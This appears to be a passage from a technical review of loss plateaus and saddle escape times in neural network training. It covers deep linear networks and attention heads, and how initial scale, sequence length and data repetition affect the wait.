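In practice, one measures the Hessian at the current weights, which are not exactly zero. Saxe and colleagues derived this Hessian for any number of equal weights. For three weights, its eigenvalue along (1, 1, 1) is 5w⁴ − 2Γw. With Γ = 1, this eigenvalue is about −0.02 at w = 0.01 and about −0.002 at w = 0.001. A smaller initial scale therefore makes the region look flatter and more like the end of training, even though the loss takes longer to drop.

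Putting this eigenvalue into the general formula also gives the wrong escape time. With μ = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 230, more than twice the true value of 99. With ε = 0.001, it gives about 3,450, while the true value is 999. The formula assumes a constant growth rate, but here the rate rises until the escape.

The size of the weights is a better guide to the escape time than the loss. If two small weights multiply each other, the logarithm of their size rises linearly with time. If three small weights multiply each other, the reciprocal of their size falls linearly and would reach zero at the escape time. With ε = 0.01, the reciprocal falls from 100 to 50 in the first 50 time units, so one can predict an escape at about 100 time units long before the loss changes.

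### Deep linear networks

A real layer has thousands of weights with different starting values. Jacot and colleagues showed why the calculation with single weights still applies to deep linear networks. They drew all the weights at random, multiplied them by a factor α, and studied gradient flow as α went to zero. The network left the origin along a path on which it behaved like a network with a single unit in each layer. The escape time was of order ln(1/α) with two weight matrices and α^(−(L−2)) with L > 2 matrices.

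Jacot and colleagues' proof covers any differentiable convex loss, provided that the largest singular value of the loss's gradient with respect to the end-to-end matrix, taken at the origin, is unique. For squared error, this gradient is proportional to the correlation between inputs and outputs, so the network first learns the strongest pattern in the data. With two or three matrices, the result holds for almost every random start. With more, they could prove only that it holds with probability at least one half, because they could not rule out training getting stuck at the origin. They conjecture that this never happens in practice.

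In *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) separately derived the same dependence on the initial scale. They also found that after the escape, deeper networks lowered their loss faster on difficult tasks, where the target depends heavily on input directions with little variance. On easy tasks, depth did not change this rate. A deep network can therefore take longer to escape and still learn faster afterward if the task is difficult.

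Saxe and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about depth. They trained linear networks with between 3 and 100 layers of units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that the training time levelled off as the depth increased. They chose the best learning rate for each depth and, more importantly, gave every network the same initial product of weights, 0.001, while Jacot and colleagues kept the scale of each layer the same. With a fixed product, a deeper network has larger weights in each layer. Three weights with a product of 0.001 start at 0.1 each and are half-way to a target of 1 after about 9 time units. Two weights with the same product start at about 0.03 each and reach that point after about 3.5 time units. Adding layers at a fixed small scale makes the initial product shrink exponentially with depth, which is why the escape takes so long.

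### Nonlinear networks and the number of small layers

Rawal and DeWeese extended the calculation to fully connected networks with smooth activation functions. In their setting, the first r weight matrices start at scale ε and the rest start at a scale of about one. They proved that the escape time τ is

- Θ(1/Γ) for r = 1,
- Θ(ln(1/ε)/Γ) for r = 2,
- Θ(ε^(−(r−2))/Γ) for r ≥ 3.

Θ means that the escape time lies between two constant multiples of the expression as ε goes to zero. The constants can depend on the network and the data, so the result gives the dependence on ε but not the exact length of a plateau. The total number of layers affects only these constants. For example, the escape time grows as log(1/ε) for a ten-layer network with two small layers and as 1/ε for a three-layer network with three small layers.

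Γ measures how strongly the target y correlates with the input x. It is the length of the vector E[yx], which on a finite training set with centred inputs is the average of yx over all examples. Doubling Γ halves the time to escape from zero if the other properties of the problem stay comparable.

The proof shows that the small layers grow together. In a linear network, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers stays constant during gradient flow, just as a² − b² does with two weights. With a smooth activation function, this difference changes, but only slightly while the function's inputs are close to zero, because the function is almost linear there. Rawal and DeWeese bounded the error over the whole escape, so they could reduce the network to a single growing quantity similar to w. The remaining layers hardly change during the escape and act as a constant factor.

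The theorem assumes a network with a single output, no biases, and an activation function that is zero at zero and has a positive slope there, such as tanh, GELU or SiLU. Training follows gradient flow on the squared loss. The inputs must have zero mean and no extreme outliers, and the initial weights must not be almost unrelated to the growing direction. Γ must also be above zero, which excludes some common test problems. For example, the parity of several independent random bits has no correlation with any single bit, so Γ is zero when parity is the target. Any escape then depends on higher-order correlations and takes a different length of time.

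### How well the depth law fits experiments

Rawal and DeWeese first solved the gradient-flow equations numerically for r from 1 to 6. For each r, they used the run with the smallest initial scale to fix the unknown constant, then predicted the escape times at the other scales. The predictions closely matched the median escape times over 12 random starts. They repeated the test on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images for r from 2 to 5. For each r, one MNIST measurement was enough to predict the escape times at the other initial scales and in the CIFAR-10 runs.

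They also tested whether Γ is the right measure of the signal. A target can contain several features whose contributions to the vector E[yx] partly cancel, which lowers Γ even though each feature is just as strong. Using 18 problems, they fitted the constant on 17 and predicted the remaining one. The average error was 0.8% with Γ and between 38% and 49% with three measures that ignore cancellation. As the cancellation between two features increased, the wait lengthened by the predicted factor.

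A further test measured how small ε has to be for the law to hold. For r = 4, the measured constant was within about 1% of its predicted value when the initial scale was 12% to 27% of the size that counted as escape. It was 3% off at 40% and almost 10% off at 60%. The results were practically the same for tanh, GELU and SiLU. The predictions also held for full-batch gradient descent and for stochastic gradient descent on small batches, although the theorem covers only gradient flow. None of these experiments used Adam, the optimiser that most practitioners use, so they don't show whether the law holds for it.

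Leaving the saddle does not guarantee a large drop in the loss. Rawal and DeWeese define escape by the size of the weights in the small layers and show that during the escape the network learns an almost linear function of its input. The loss can then fall by no more than the share of the target that a linear function explains. If this share is 5%, the escape appears as a small dip, and a later plateau, which their theory does not cover, may hide the network's progress on the rest.

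### Using the law for a transformer

Rawal and DeWeese's theorem does not cover transformers, which have attention, residual connections, many outputs and usually a cross-entropy loss. One cannot simply set r to the number of layers, because with residual connections, small weights multiply each other mostly within single blocks. Within an attention block, the number of factors also depends on which matrices have already grown.

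Shrinking only the suspected weights tests whether they cause the plateau, and it can also measure r, the number of small factors multiplied together. One run starts from a random draw of those weights and a second from the same draw divided by ten, with all other weights the same in both. Dividing by ten lengthens the wait by a fixed amount if r = 2, makes it ten times as long if r = 3, and makes it a hundred times as long if r = 4. A third run, with the weights divided by a hundred, helps confirm the pattern, because a logarithm and a weak power can look alike over a single factor of ten. The runs should use plain gradient descent with the same small learning rate, since Adam can hide the dependence on ε.

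## Which transformer weights leave zero first

In an attention head with softmax, small value and output matrices grow before small query and key matrices do. The derivative of the head's output with respect to a single attention score explains why. Raising the score between positions i and j changes the output at position i at the rate

A_ij W_O W_V (h_j − h̄_i),

where h_j is the vector at position j and h̄_i is the average of these vectors, weighted by row i of the attention map. If W_O W_V is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing, so moving attention from one position to another hardly affects the loss.

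The gradient for the query matrix W_Q has the key, value and output matrices W_K, W_V and W_O as factors. The gradient for W_V has only W_O as a factor, because the softmax starts out as an even average over positions, which is already useful. If all four matrices start at scale ε, W_V and W_O grow at a constant relative rate, while the relative rate of W_Q and W_K is proportional to ε². With ε = 0.01, the query and key matrices initially grow about 10,000 times more slowly relative to their size. Linear attention lacks this ordering because its output is a product of all four matrices, so each gradient has the other three as factors.

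Mathematical analyses of three simplified transformers give the same order in which the weights leave zero, but different lengths for the first plateau.

### One entry at a time in a diagonal transformer

Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave the first proof that a transformer learns in stages. Their model can have any number of layers and heads, with softmax attention and residual connections, but all four matrices in each head are diagonal, so each matrix only rescales the coordinates of a vector. They train the attention weights and keep the feed-forward blocks fixed.

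With diagonal matrices, the score between two vectors x and x′ is Σ_k q_k m_k x_k x′_k, where q_k and m_k are the diagonal entries of W_Q and W_K. The loss therefore depends on these entries only through the products q_k m_k, and the same is true of the value and output entries. Let u_i and v_i be the two weights in the i-th such product, and let g_i be minus the derivative of the loss with respect to u_i v_i. Gradient flow gives

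du_i/dt = g_i v_i and dv_i/dt = g_i u_i.

These are the equations of the model with two weights a and b, except that g_i, which depends on all the products together, replaces the error s − ab. Adding them gives dw_i/dt = g_i w_i for the sum w_i = u_i + v_i. While all the weights are near zero, g_i stays close to its value at zero, so

w_i(t) ≈ w_i(0) e^(g_i(0)t).

If g_i(0) is negative, the sum shrinks, but the difference u_i − v_i grows at the rate |g_i(0)| and the product becomes negative. The initial weights are random numbers multiplied by a small factor α, so the first pair reaches ordinary size at about

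t = ln(1/α) / max_i |g_i(0)|.

This is the usual escape time, with the largest |g_i(0)| as the growth rate. For every query–key product, g_i(0) is zero because the value–output products in the same head are zero at that point. The first pair to escape must therefore come from a value matrix and an output matrix.

The pair with the largest growth rate escapes alone if α is small enough. Suppose the two largest rates are 1 and 0.5. When the faster pair reaches 1, the slower one has reached about 0.1 if α = 0.01, which is not negligible, but only 10⁻⁴ if α = 10⁻⁸. After the escape, the faster pair settles at a new fixed point within a time that does not depend on α, and the other weights begin growing at the rates g_i at that point. The query–key products in that head now receive a training signal, but their weights are still at about scale α.

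The theorem describes the limit as α goes to zero. Each plateau lasts a time of order ln(1/α), and at most one more product becomes nonzero at the end of it. The rank of a diagonal matrix is its number of nonzero entries, so in each stage at most one head changes rank, with either its query–key product or its value–output product gaining one.

Besides diagonal weights, the proof assumes that no two pairs escape at the same moment, that each fixed point is a strict minimum for the weights that are already active, and that small disturbances do not change where a drop ends. The strict-minimum condition rules out losses whose minimum lies at infinity, as with cross-entropy when the model can fit the data perfectly.

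Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked the result on a single diagonal head trained to imitate another, using 1,000 random sequences and values of α from 0.1 down to 10⁻³². Steps were already visible at α = 0.01 and became sharper as α shrank. When they disturbed the active weights during a plateau, the weights quickly returned to their previous path. Plateaus at α = 10⁻³² are only about 16 times as long as at α = 0.01, because their length scales with ln(1/α), which is about 74 in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

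### The rank of the weight change in ordinary transformers

They also trained ordinary transformers, with full matrices, layer normalisation, cross-entropy loss and Adam. Besides the vision transformers, they trained the language model GPT-2 for three passes through WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In GPT-2, the stable rank of the change in each product rose gradually but stayed small throughout training. Vision transformers trained with stochastic gradient descent behaved similarly.

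In a more direct test, Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained a six-layer vision transformer on CIFAR-10 several times, each time multiplying the initial weights of all layers except the one that embeds the image patches by a different factor. Smaller factors led to a lower final rank and to more distinct steps in the singular values of the weight change. The theory predicts both results, and they occurred with Adam and layer normalisation.

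A low-rank change is still weak evidence about plateaus, because it can arise without any saddle, for example if the gradients have low rank from the start. The rank curves also average over all heads in a layer, which hides the moment when a particular head gains a direction. Checking whether those moments coincide with drops in the loss would be a stronger test.

### Value weights first, query and key weights later

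*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) drops the assumption of diagonal matrices. Its model has one softmax attention head followed by a feed-forward block with two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, and a tanh activation. The model is trained to classify sequences as y = +1 or y = −1 with the exponential loss e^(−yf), where f is the model's output. All weights start at scale ε.

Expanding the loss around zero shows which weights matter first. Attention is still nearly even, so the leading term contains only the average token vector x̄ of each sequence and the product W_V W₁ W₂. The query and key matrices first appear in a term with two more small factors. While the weights are small, training therefore amounts to increasing

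E = v W_V W₁ W₂,

where v is the direction of the average of y x̄ over the training examples. The length of that average is the quantity Γ in Rawal and DeWeese's law.

Because three small matrices are multiplied together here, escaping from zero takes time of order 1/ε rather than ln(1/ε). Chen and Luo prove that once E is positive, E^(−1/3) falls at a rate of at least 1 in suitably rescaled time. If E = w³ for a single weight w, then 1/w falls at least linearly, as it does with three equal weights. E^(−1/3) therefore reaches zero in finite time. E becomes infinite at that point, which marks the escape from zero.

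E starts out negative for half of all random starts, because flipping the sign of W₂ flips the sign of E. Chen and Luo prove that E still becomes positive for almost every start. To do so, they have to rule out the case where E keeps rising towards zero without ever reaching it, which would leave the model stuck near its starting point.

As E grows, the columns of W_V line up in a single direction, so the matrix comes close to rank one. Chen and Luo call this condensation. Their proof assumes that the hidden units already contribute to E with the same sign and in broadly similar directions. In a one-layer model trained on synthetic data, nearly all units and pairs of units met this condition within 200 steps.

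For the next stage, Chen and Luo assume that W_V, W₁ and W₂ have almost stopped changing while W_Q and W_K are still small. The query and key matrices then follow linear equations,

dW_Q/dt = F W_K and dW_K/dt = Fᵀ W_Q,

where the matrix F depends on the data, the remaining errors and the weights that have already grown. Each singular value of F acts like s in the model with two weights. The parts of W_Q and W_K that belong to the largest one, σ₁, grow fastest, so both matrices also approach rank one if σ₁ is unique. If they start this stage at size δ, the wait is about (1/σ₁) ln(1/δ).

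The synthetic run followed this order. The loss first fell quickly while the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, hardly changed, and then reached a long plateau. During the plateau, the other matrices barely changed direction, and the effective rank of W_Q and W_K fell sharply. A two-layer transformer trained on WikiText, with residual connections but no layer normalisation, showed the same sequence.

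The weak point is the assumption that the other weights settle while W_Q and W_K are still small. Chen and Luo prove how the first stage begins and what happens if the other weights settle, but they don't prove this step between the two stages. They and two co-authors later derived it in a simpler model.

### From zero to the token frequencies

Chen and colleagues reduce the transformer to an embedding matrix W_E, one softmax head without value or output matrices, and a matrix W_U that turns the head's output into predictions. The model has no residual connections, feed-forward block or layer normalisation.

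The sequences come from a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one. With probability λ the chain repeats the current token, and otherwise it draws the next token at random according to fixed frequencies π. One token is common and the other d − 1 are equally rare. The model has to predict the token that follows a long sequence.

At zero, the attention is an even average and the model predicts every token with probability 1/d. The gradient with respect to the product W_E W_U has the entries −π_i(π_j − 1/d), so it is not zero. The gradient with respect to the attention scores is exactly zero, because it has W_E W_U as a factor. The query and key matrices therefore have no first-order signal, and the linearised equations contain only the other two:

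dW_E/dt = π(π − 1/d)ᵀ W_Uᵀ and dW_U/dt = W_Eᵀ π(π − 1/d)ᵀ.

The matrix π(π − 1/d)ᵀ has rank one, so only one pattern over the tokens grows. All token embeddings come to point in the same direction a, which depends on the random start, and each embedding's length becomes proportional to its token's frequency. The growth rate is |π| · |π − 1/d|, where bars denote vector length, so it rises as the frequencies become less equal.

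This growth ends when the model predicts the frequencies π for every current token. The correct prediction after token i puts weight λ on i and weight 1 − λ on π, so the model is still wrong for every token, but its errors average to zero over all current tokens. Because the attention is the same for every current token, the gradients for W_E and W_U depend only on this average error, so they are zero. The gradients for W_Q and W_K are also zero, because each has the other matrix as a factor and both matrices are zero. This is a second fixed point, where the embeddings are large but W_Q and W_K are still zero.

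Linearising again at this point splits the equations into two separate groups. Deviations in W_E and W_U shrink or stay constant. The query and key matrices follow

dW_Q/dt = c a aᵀ W_K and dW_K/dt = c a aᵀ W_Q.

Their components along a behave like two weights near zero with growth rate c, and no other components grow. The fixed point is therefore a saddle whose only way out is through attention. The rate is

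c = λκ⁴V² / (|π|³ |π − 1/d|),

where κ is the size of W_E and W_U at the saddle, and V = Σπ_i³ − (Σπ_i²)² is the variance of the frequency of a randomly drawn token. If λ is zero, the next token does not depend on the current one, so attention has nothing to add and c is zero.

The table shows how much the two rates can differ, using three tokens with frequencies 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and λ = 0.8. Each wait is an estimate in gradient-flow time, equal to ln(1/ε) divided by the growth rate.

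| Fixed point | Loss | Weights that grow | Growth rate | Wait, ε = 0.01 | Wait, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 1.10 | W_E and W_U | 0.217 | 21 | 32 |
| Token frequencies | 0.95 | W_Q and W_K | 0.023 | 200 | 310 |

The best possible predictor has a loss of 0.41, so the first escape accounts for only about a fifth of the possible improvement. The next drop then takes almost ten times as long to arrive. On a plot of the whole run, the plateau with weights near zero would look like a brief shoulder, and the one at a loss of 0.95 would look like the main plateau.

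Chen and colleagues also prove that training gets from zero to the neighbourhood of the second saddle in a time of order ln(1/ε), and that W_Q and W_K are still small at that point. However, they prove only that the weights come within a fixed small distance of the saddle, while the theorem about the growth of attention assumes a distance of order ε, so a gap remains between the two results.

### Focus and dilution

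As W_Q and W_K grow, the model first attends too much to the common token, a stage Chen and colleagues call focus. Let γ_i be the size of token i's embedding along a, and let η be the product of the sizes of W_Q and W_K. The score between current token i and earlier token j is ηγ_iγ_j. At the second saddle, γ is proportional to frequency, so the common token gets the highest score from every current token.

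Focused attention helps after the common token, which tends to repeat, but it is wrong after a rare one. The embeddings correct this in the dilution stage. Chen and colleagues linearise the equations for γ, the corresponding sizes in W_U, and η, and show that a weighted difference between the common token's embedding and the rare ones grows exponentially. The rare embeddings shrink, which lowers ηγ_iγ_j for rare current tokens and spreads their attention more evenly. The common token's embedding is still large, so that token continues to attend to itself.

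The model then reaches another fixed point, where it distinguishes the common token from the rest but treats all rare tokens alike. If the rare tokens have exactly equal frequencies, the model cannot escape this point under the linearised equations. Chen and colleagues analysed the case of two rare tokens whose frequencies differ slightly, by +δ and −δ from their average. A new embedding direction then grows at a rate of order δ, while the other new growth rates are at most of order δ². The length of the plateau should therefore be inversely proportional to δ.

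In the synthetic experiment, the same cycle started again with the second most common token. The idea that each cycle repeats the analysis with one fewer token is a hypothesis based on this run and not part of the proof.

The synthetic experiment used sequences of 20 tokens, a width of 256, Adam, λ = 0.8 and initial weights with a standard deviation of 1/256. Chen and colleagues give the token frequencies as 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01 in one place, but say in another that each token is half as frequent as the one before. In both descriptions the rare tokens have different frequencies, whereas the proof covers only equally rare ones.

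The embedding and output matrices came close to rank one while W_Q and W_K still looked random. Then W_Q and W_K also lined up, and the loss fell substantially. Between steps 350 and 550, attention to the most common token rose for every current token. After that, this attention fell for all current tokens except the most common one, and the embeddings of rare tokens shrank before growing in a new direction.

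Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same small model on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. Attention again went first to very common tokens, such as "the", "a" and the space, and later moved away from them. On WikiText, attention from the word "continue" moved to the space, became more even, and finally settled on "continue" itself. Most of the tracked embeddings shrank during dilution. Occasionally even those of the most common tokens did, which Chen and colleagues attribute to differences between batches in a single pass through the data.

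These runs confirm the order of events but not the predicted waiting times. They all started from the same initial scale ε, so they cannot show whether the plateaus lengthen with ln(1/ε).

### Plateaus at a partial solution

The three models give different laws for the first escape because different numbers of small matrices multiply each other.

| Model | Weights that grow first | First wait | Later waits |
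|---|---|---|---|
| Boix-Adserà and colleagues | One value–output pair | ln(1/ε) | ln(1/ε) |
| Chen and Luo | W_V, W₁ and W₂ | 1/ε | ln(1/ε) for W_Q and W_K |
| Chen and colleagues | W_E and W_U | ln(1/ε) | ln(1/ε) for W_Q and W_K |

Chen and Luo's model has the longest first wait because it has no residual connections, so every signal must pass through three small matrices. A residual connection around the attention head would leave a path through only W₁ and W₂. The formula for the first wait therefore depends on the architecture. In the last two models, however, the wait for W_Q and W_K is logarithmic because only those two matrices are still small by then.

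Both models therefore plateau at a partial solution, where only the query and key matrices are still near zero. The loss at such a plateau is the lowest the model can reach with nearly even attention, which is 0.95 in the three-token example.

The explanation fits Gopalani and Hu's finding that the plateau disappears when the model starts with trained embeddings, queries and keys. But their head used linear attention, so the argument based on the even average does not directly apply. Condensation may explain why hidden states are nearly parallel in early Pythia checkpoints, since a rank-one value matrix makes all of a head's outputs parallel. Measuring the stable rank of the change in W_V at those checkpoints would test this.

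Sahasrabudhe's plateau at log K must have another cause, since it also appeared in networks without attention.

Chen and Luo's linear equations suggest a way to estimate how much longer the weights in a real run will stay near zero. The attention scores in a head depend on W_Q and W_K only through the matrix B = W_Qᵀ W_K. Automatic differentiation gives the derivative of the loss with respect to B at any checkpoint. The largest singular value σ of this derivative is the fastest rate at which W_Q and W_K can grow under gradient flow. If the part of W_Q and W_K in the corresponding singular direction has size δ, the remaining time is roughly (1/σ) ln(1/δ). The estimate fails if σ changes during that time, so repeating it at several checkpoints is worthwhile.

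### How far the assumptions carry

All three proofs assume that the initial scale is extremely small. Chen and colleagues use a standard deviation of 1/256, which is 16 times smaller than 1/√256, the dividing line that Jacot and colleagues found for wide linear networks. Ordinary models often start closer to that line. The product of their value and output matrices is then noticeable from the first step, so W_Q and W_K get a noticeable gradient immediately and the stages overlap.

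In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), β, a product of learned matrices, grows roughly in proportion to time when the attention weights start large. When they start small, β grows much more slowly and not in proportion to time. An exponential formula for the wait therefore does not suit models that start with large attention weights.

The restriction to one layer and one head seems less serious. The derivative at the start of this section applies to every softmax head in a network of any depth, since it concerns only the head's own output. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) analyses a model with several heads and likewise finds that the initial rate of change of attention is zero when the value weights are zero, so the values move first. With many layers, it is harder to predict which head will grow first, because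 the signal to one head depends on what the others have learned.

Layer normalisation rescales the vector at each position to a standard length, and none of the three proofs includes it in its standard form. With layer normalisation, small embeddings no longer make the attention scores small, so the formula for c does not apply. But a head whose value and output matrices are near zero still outputs almost nothing, so its query and key matrices should still grow later. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained vision transformers with layer normalisation and found that the initial scale affected the rank, but they did not compare when the different matrices began to grow.

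W_Q and W_K still moved last in Chen and colleagues' synthetic run, even though it used Adam. Adam could have removed this ordering, since small gradients barely slow it. A possible reason for the delay is the small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that Adam adds to the typical gradient size before dividing by it. At the run's initial weight scale, the gradients for W_Q start around 10⁻¹¹ by a rough estimate, so the constant dominates and the steps are tiny. With larger initial weights, the gradients exceed the constant and W_Q and W_K can move from the start. Repeating the run with a much smaller constant would show whether the constant causes the delay.

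## How sequence length and repetition in the data change the wait

An untrained softmax head spreads its attention evenly. If the answer depends on one token out of T, that token starts with a weight of 1/T, so the training signal through it is proportionally weak. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet and colleagues derived a formula for the resulting plateau and tested it on transformers.

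### One relevant token out of T

In their simplest task, each input is a sequence of T random vectors x₁ to x_T with d entries each, and the target is W\*x_T, where W\* is a fixed matrix. The model has to learn both W\* and the fact that only the last vector matters. Its output is

y = W Σ_t A_t x_t,

where the weights A_t are the softmax of T trainable scores a_t. The scores do not depend on the content of the tokens, so this head can only learn which position to attend to.

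All scores start equal and W starts at zero. Under gradient flow, the scores of the irrelevant positions stay equal to each other, so a single number, Δa = a_T − a_t for any earlier position t, describes the attention. W moves only in the direction of W\*, so a second number w, its length in that direction, describes the matrix. The attention on the last token is

A = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa)),

and the whole model follows two equations:

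dw/dt = A(√d − Aw)/d − (1 − A)²w / (d(T − 1)),

dΔa/dt = A(1 − A) [ w(√d − Aw)/d + (1 − A)w² / (d(T − 1)) ].

The first term in each equation comes from the relevant token, and the second comes from the noise that the other tokens add. At the start, w = 0 and A = 1/T. Every term in the second equation contains w, so attention does not change at first, while w grows at the rate 1/(√d·T).

For large d and T, linearising around the start gives

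dw/dt = c(1 + Δa) and dΔa/dt = cw, with c = 1/(√d·T).

The square root covers d only, because the factor 1/T is the initial attention and the factor 1/√d comes from the size of the target signal. These are the equations of the model with two weights near zero, with w and 1 + Δa in the place of the two weights and c as the growth rate. Their fixed point lies at w = 0 and Δa = −1, and it is a saddle. Training starts at w = 0 and Δa = 0, near this saddle but not on it, and follows

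w = sinh(ct) and Δa = cosh(ct) − 1.

Early on, w is about ct and Δa is about (ct)²/2. The matrix has to align with W\* before attention receives a signal, just as small value and output matrices grow before small query and key matrices. Once w has grown, more attention on x_T lowers the loss and strengthens the signal for w. When most of the attention is on x_T, the loss is roughly (Aw − √d)²/(2d), a two-weight loss in the product Aw, and it drops steeply.

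The saddle exists only in the linear approximation. In the exact equations, w still grows at Δa = −1, at about 37% of its initial speed. It stops growing only in the limit where the head puts no attention on the relevant token.

The initial scale of W hardly matters in this model. A random matrix with entries of the usual size, 1/√d, is almost perpendicular to W\*, so w starts at about 1/√d, which is small compared with the distance of 1 to the saddle. Zucchet and colleagues simulated the model with such matrices, using T = 256, d = 256 and batches of 32 examples, and the runs from all five seeds closely followed the two equations. The plateau is long because c, which depends on the data, is small.

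### The escape time and its error

Under the linear solution, the loss falls from ½ to ½(1 − c·sinh(2ct)). Let f be the fraction of the loss that training has to remove before the plateau counts as over. (The paper calls this fraction ε, which is unrelated to the initial scale.) Solving for the time and simplifying for large √d·T gives

t = (√d·T/2) · ln(f·√d·T).

With d = 64, T = 512 and f = 0.8, √d·T is 4,096 and the escape time is about 16,600 time units. Doubling T to 1,024 slightly more than doubles the escape time, to about 36,000, because of the logarithm. A more careful simplification keeps a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which lengthens both times by roughly a tenth.

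The simulated waits are much shorter. The power law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their simulations is

1.51 · T^0.99 · d^0.49,

which gives only about 5,600 time units for the same case. The linear formula overshoots because it treats attention as growing in proportion to 1 + Δa, whereas the softmax makes it grow exponentially with Δa. At 16,600 time units the linear solution has w at about 29, although the value that solves the task is √d = 8.

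Keeping the exponential is not difficult. While A is still small, it is about e^Δa/T, and ignoring the noise terms leaves

dw/dt = c·e^Δa and dΔa/dt = c·w·e^Δa.

Dividing the second equation by the first shows that Δa = w²/2, so dw/dt = c·e^(w²/2). In this approximation, w becomes infinite after a time of √(π/2)/c, or about 1.25·√d·T.

| Estimate for d = 64 | T = 512 | T = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 16,600 | 36,000 |
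| Linear formula with the factor of 2 | 18,000 | 38,800 |
| Exponential attention, 1.25·√d·T | 5,100 | 10,300 |
| Power law fitted to simulations | 5,600 | 11,100 |

The wait therefore has no logarithm in it, which explains why the fitted exponents are so close to 1 for T and ½ for d. The linear formula gives nearly the right dependence on the data, but the waits it predicts are about three times too long when f is as large as 0.8.

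### Repeating the relevant token in the context

Natural text often repeats a name or a term several times within a few paragraphs. To model this, Zucchet and colleagues placed B copies of the relevant token in each sequence, always at the same positions. Uniform attention then gives the relevant tokens a total weight of B/T instead of 1/T, and the growth rate becomes

c = B/(√d·T).

In the simulations, the wait fell as B^(−0.99), where B is the number of copies of the relevant token, so four copies should cut it to about a quarter, and a sequence of length T with B copies behaves like one of length T/B. The simple model cannot identify the relevant token by its content, so it needs the copies at test time too. Zucchet and colleagues therefore measured the test loss with the same B as in training.

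Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, applied the same idea to language models with about 340 million weights. In ordinary web text, only about 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the context, so training put little pressure on the models to learn to look such pairs up. Repeating sentences within the context during the last fifth of training improved recall without changing the architecture or the number of training tokens, but it slightly worsened general language modelling. The experiment used linear attention and measured final recall rather than plateau length, so it supports the practical point more than the formula.

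### Repeating examples across the training data

The second kind of repetition happens between sequences. With probability p, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant token by one particular vector, the same one throughout training. The column of W that handles this vector then learns faster than the others. Its progress gives attention an early signal, and the increased attention speeds up the remaining columns. Linearising the equations, which now need a third variable, gives a wait proportional to

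√d·T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²).

With d = 64, repeating the vector in 25% of the sequences roughly halves the wait, and repeating it in 50% cuts the wait to about a quarter. When every sequence repeats the vector (p = 1), the wait doesn't depend on the dimension d, because the model only has to learn what to do with that one vector.

The simulated waits, measured on test data without repetition, followed 2.15 times this expression raised to the power 1.02. The fit predicts ratios between waits more reliably than absolute times. At p = 0, d = 64 and the sequence length of 4,096 used in these simulations, it predicts about twice the wait that the fit for B does for the same problem.

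The gain is temporary because the other columns receive less training signal as p rises. A model trained on repeated examples therefore escapes earlier but learns the rest of the task more slowly. More realistic models can also overfit to the repeated examples.

In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation of why repetition helps. They trained two-layer networks to compute the product of 6 out of 20 inputs, each +1 or −1, using every example in the training set at every step. With 16,384 examples, the network succeeded after about 1,500 steps. With all 1,048,576 possible inputs, it needed more than 2,000 steps, each requiring 64 times as much computation. Every example appeared once per step in both cases, so the number of repetitions per step and the noise from random batches cannot explain the difference.

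The proposed explanation is that a small sample contains chance correlations between inputs and labels. These correlations make the output layer grow faster, and a larger output layer speeds up feature learning in the layer below. Training first on a small set with random labels gave a comparable speedup, even though those labels contain no information about the task. Adjusting the initial scale or the learning rate of each layer removed much of the advantage of small datasets.

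In both explanations, one factor of a product grows early and speeds up the growth of the other. In the model of Zucchet and colleagues, the early growth comes from a correct part of the solution, whereas in Liu and colleagues' explanation an accidental bias is enough. Either could contribute to the plateau at log K that Sahasrabudhe measured, which lasted longer when there were more different examples. Repeating Liu and colleagues' random-label test on Sahasrabudhe's task would help to distinguish the two explanations.

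### Transformers and the choice of optimiser

For a more realistic test, Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four heads using Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The relevant token now appeared at a random position, and an extra input feature marked it. The model had residual connections and feed-forward blocks but no layer normalisation. Its loss also had a plateau and a sharp drop, and the number of steps before the drop followed

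0.76 · d^1.29 · T^0.80 · B^(−0.80).

Doubling the sequence length made the plateau 1.7 times as long, compared with 2 times in the simple model. Doubling d made it 2.4 times as long, compared with 1.4 times. The simple model's formula therefore gives the right direction for each effect, but extrapolating to a real run with its exponents would lead to large errors.

Several changes to the experiment altered the exponents:

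| Model | Relevant position | Optimiser | Exponent of d | Exponent of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | Fixed | Gradient flow | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Two layers, four heads | Random | Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 |
| One layer, one head | Random | Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| One layer, one head | Random | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.44 | 1.07 |

With stochastic gradient descent, the wait grew almost in proportion to T, as the theory predicts. Adam roughly halved the exponent on T and was almost a hundred times faster on the hardest versions of the task. This fits how Adam rescales small gradients, since a long sequence mostly makes the gradients smaller. With either optimiser, the wait depended on d much more strongly than the theory predicts.

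In a separate comparison, the exponent of T fell from 0.58 to 0.29 when the relevant token always stood at the same position. A transformer can learn a fixed position from the positional encodings, which is apparently easier than finding a marked token wherever it occurs. Adding heads or layers changed the length of the plateau much less than changing the data did. The plateau grew as the number of heads to the power 0.16 and as the number of layers to the power 0.06, although Zucchet and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for each size. Longer contexts also lengthened the plateaus in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments on cellular automata.

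Repeating the relevant token B times within a sequence shortened the transformer's wait about as much as dividing the sequence length by B. Repeating examples also shortened the wait, and the effect was greater for larger d, but no power law fitted these runs.

### Recalling a pair from the context

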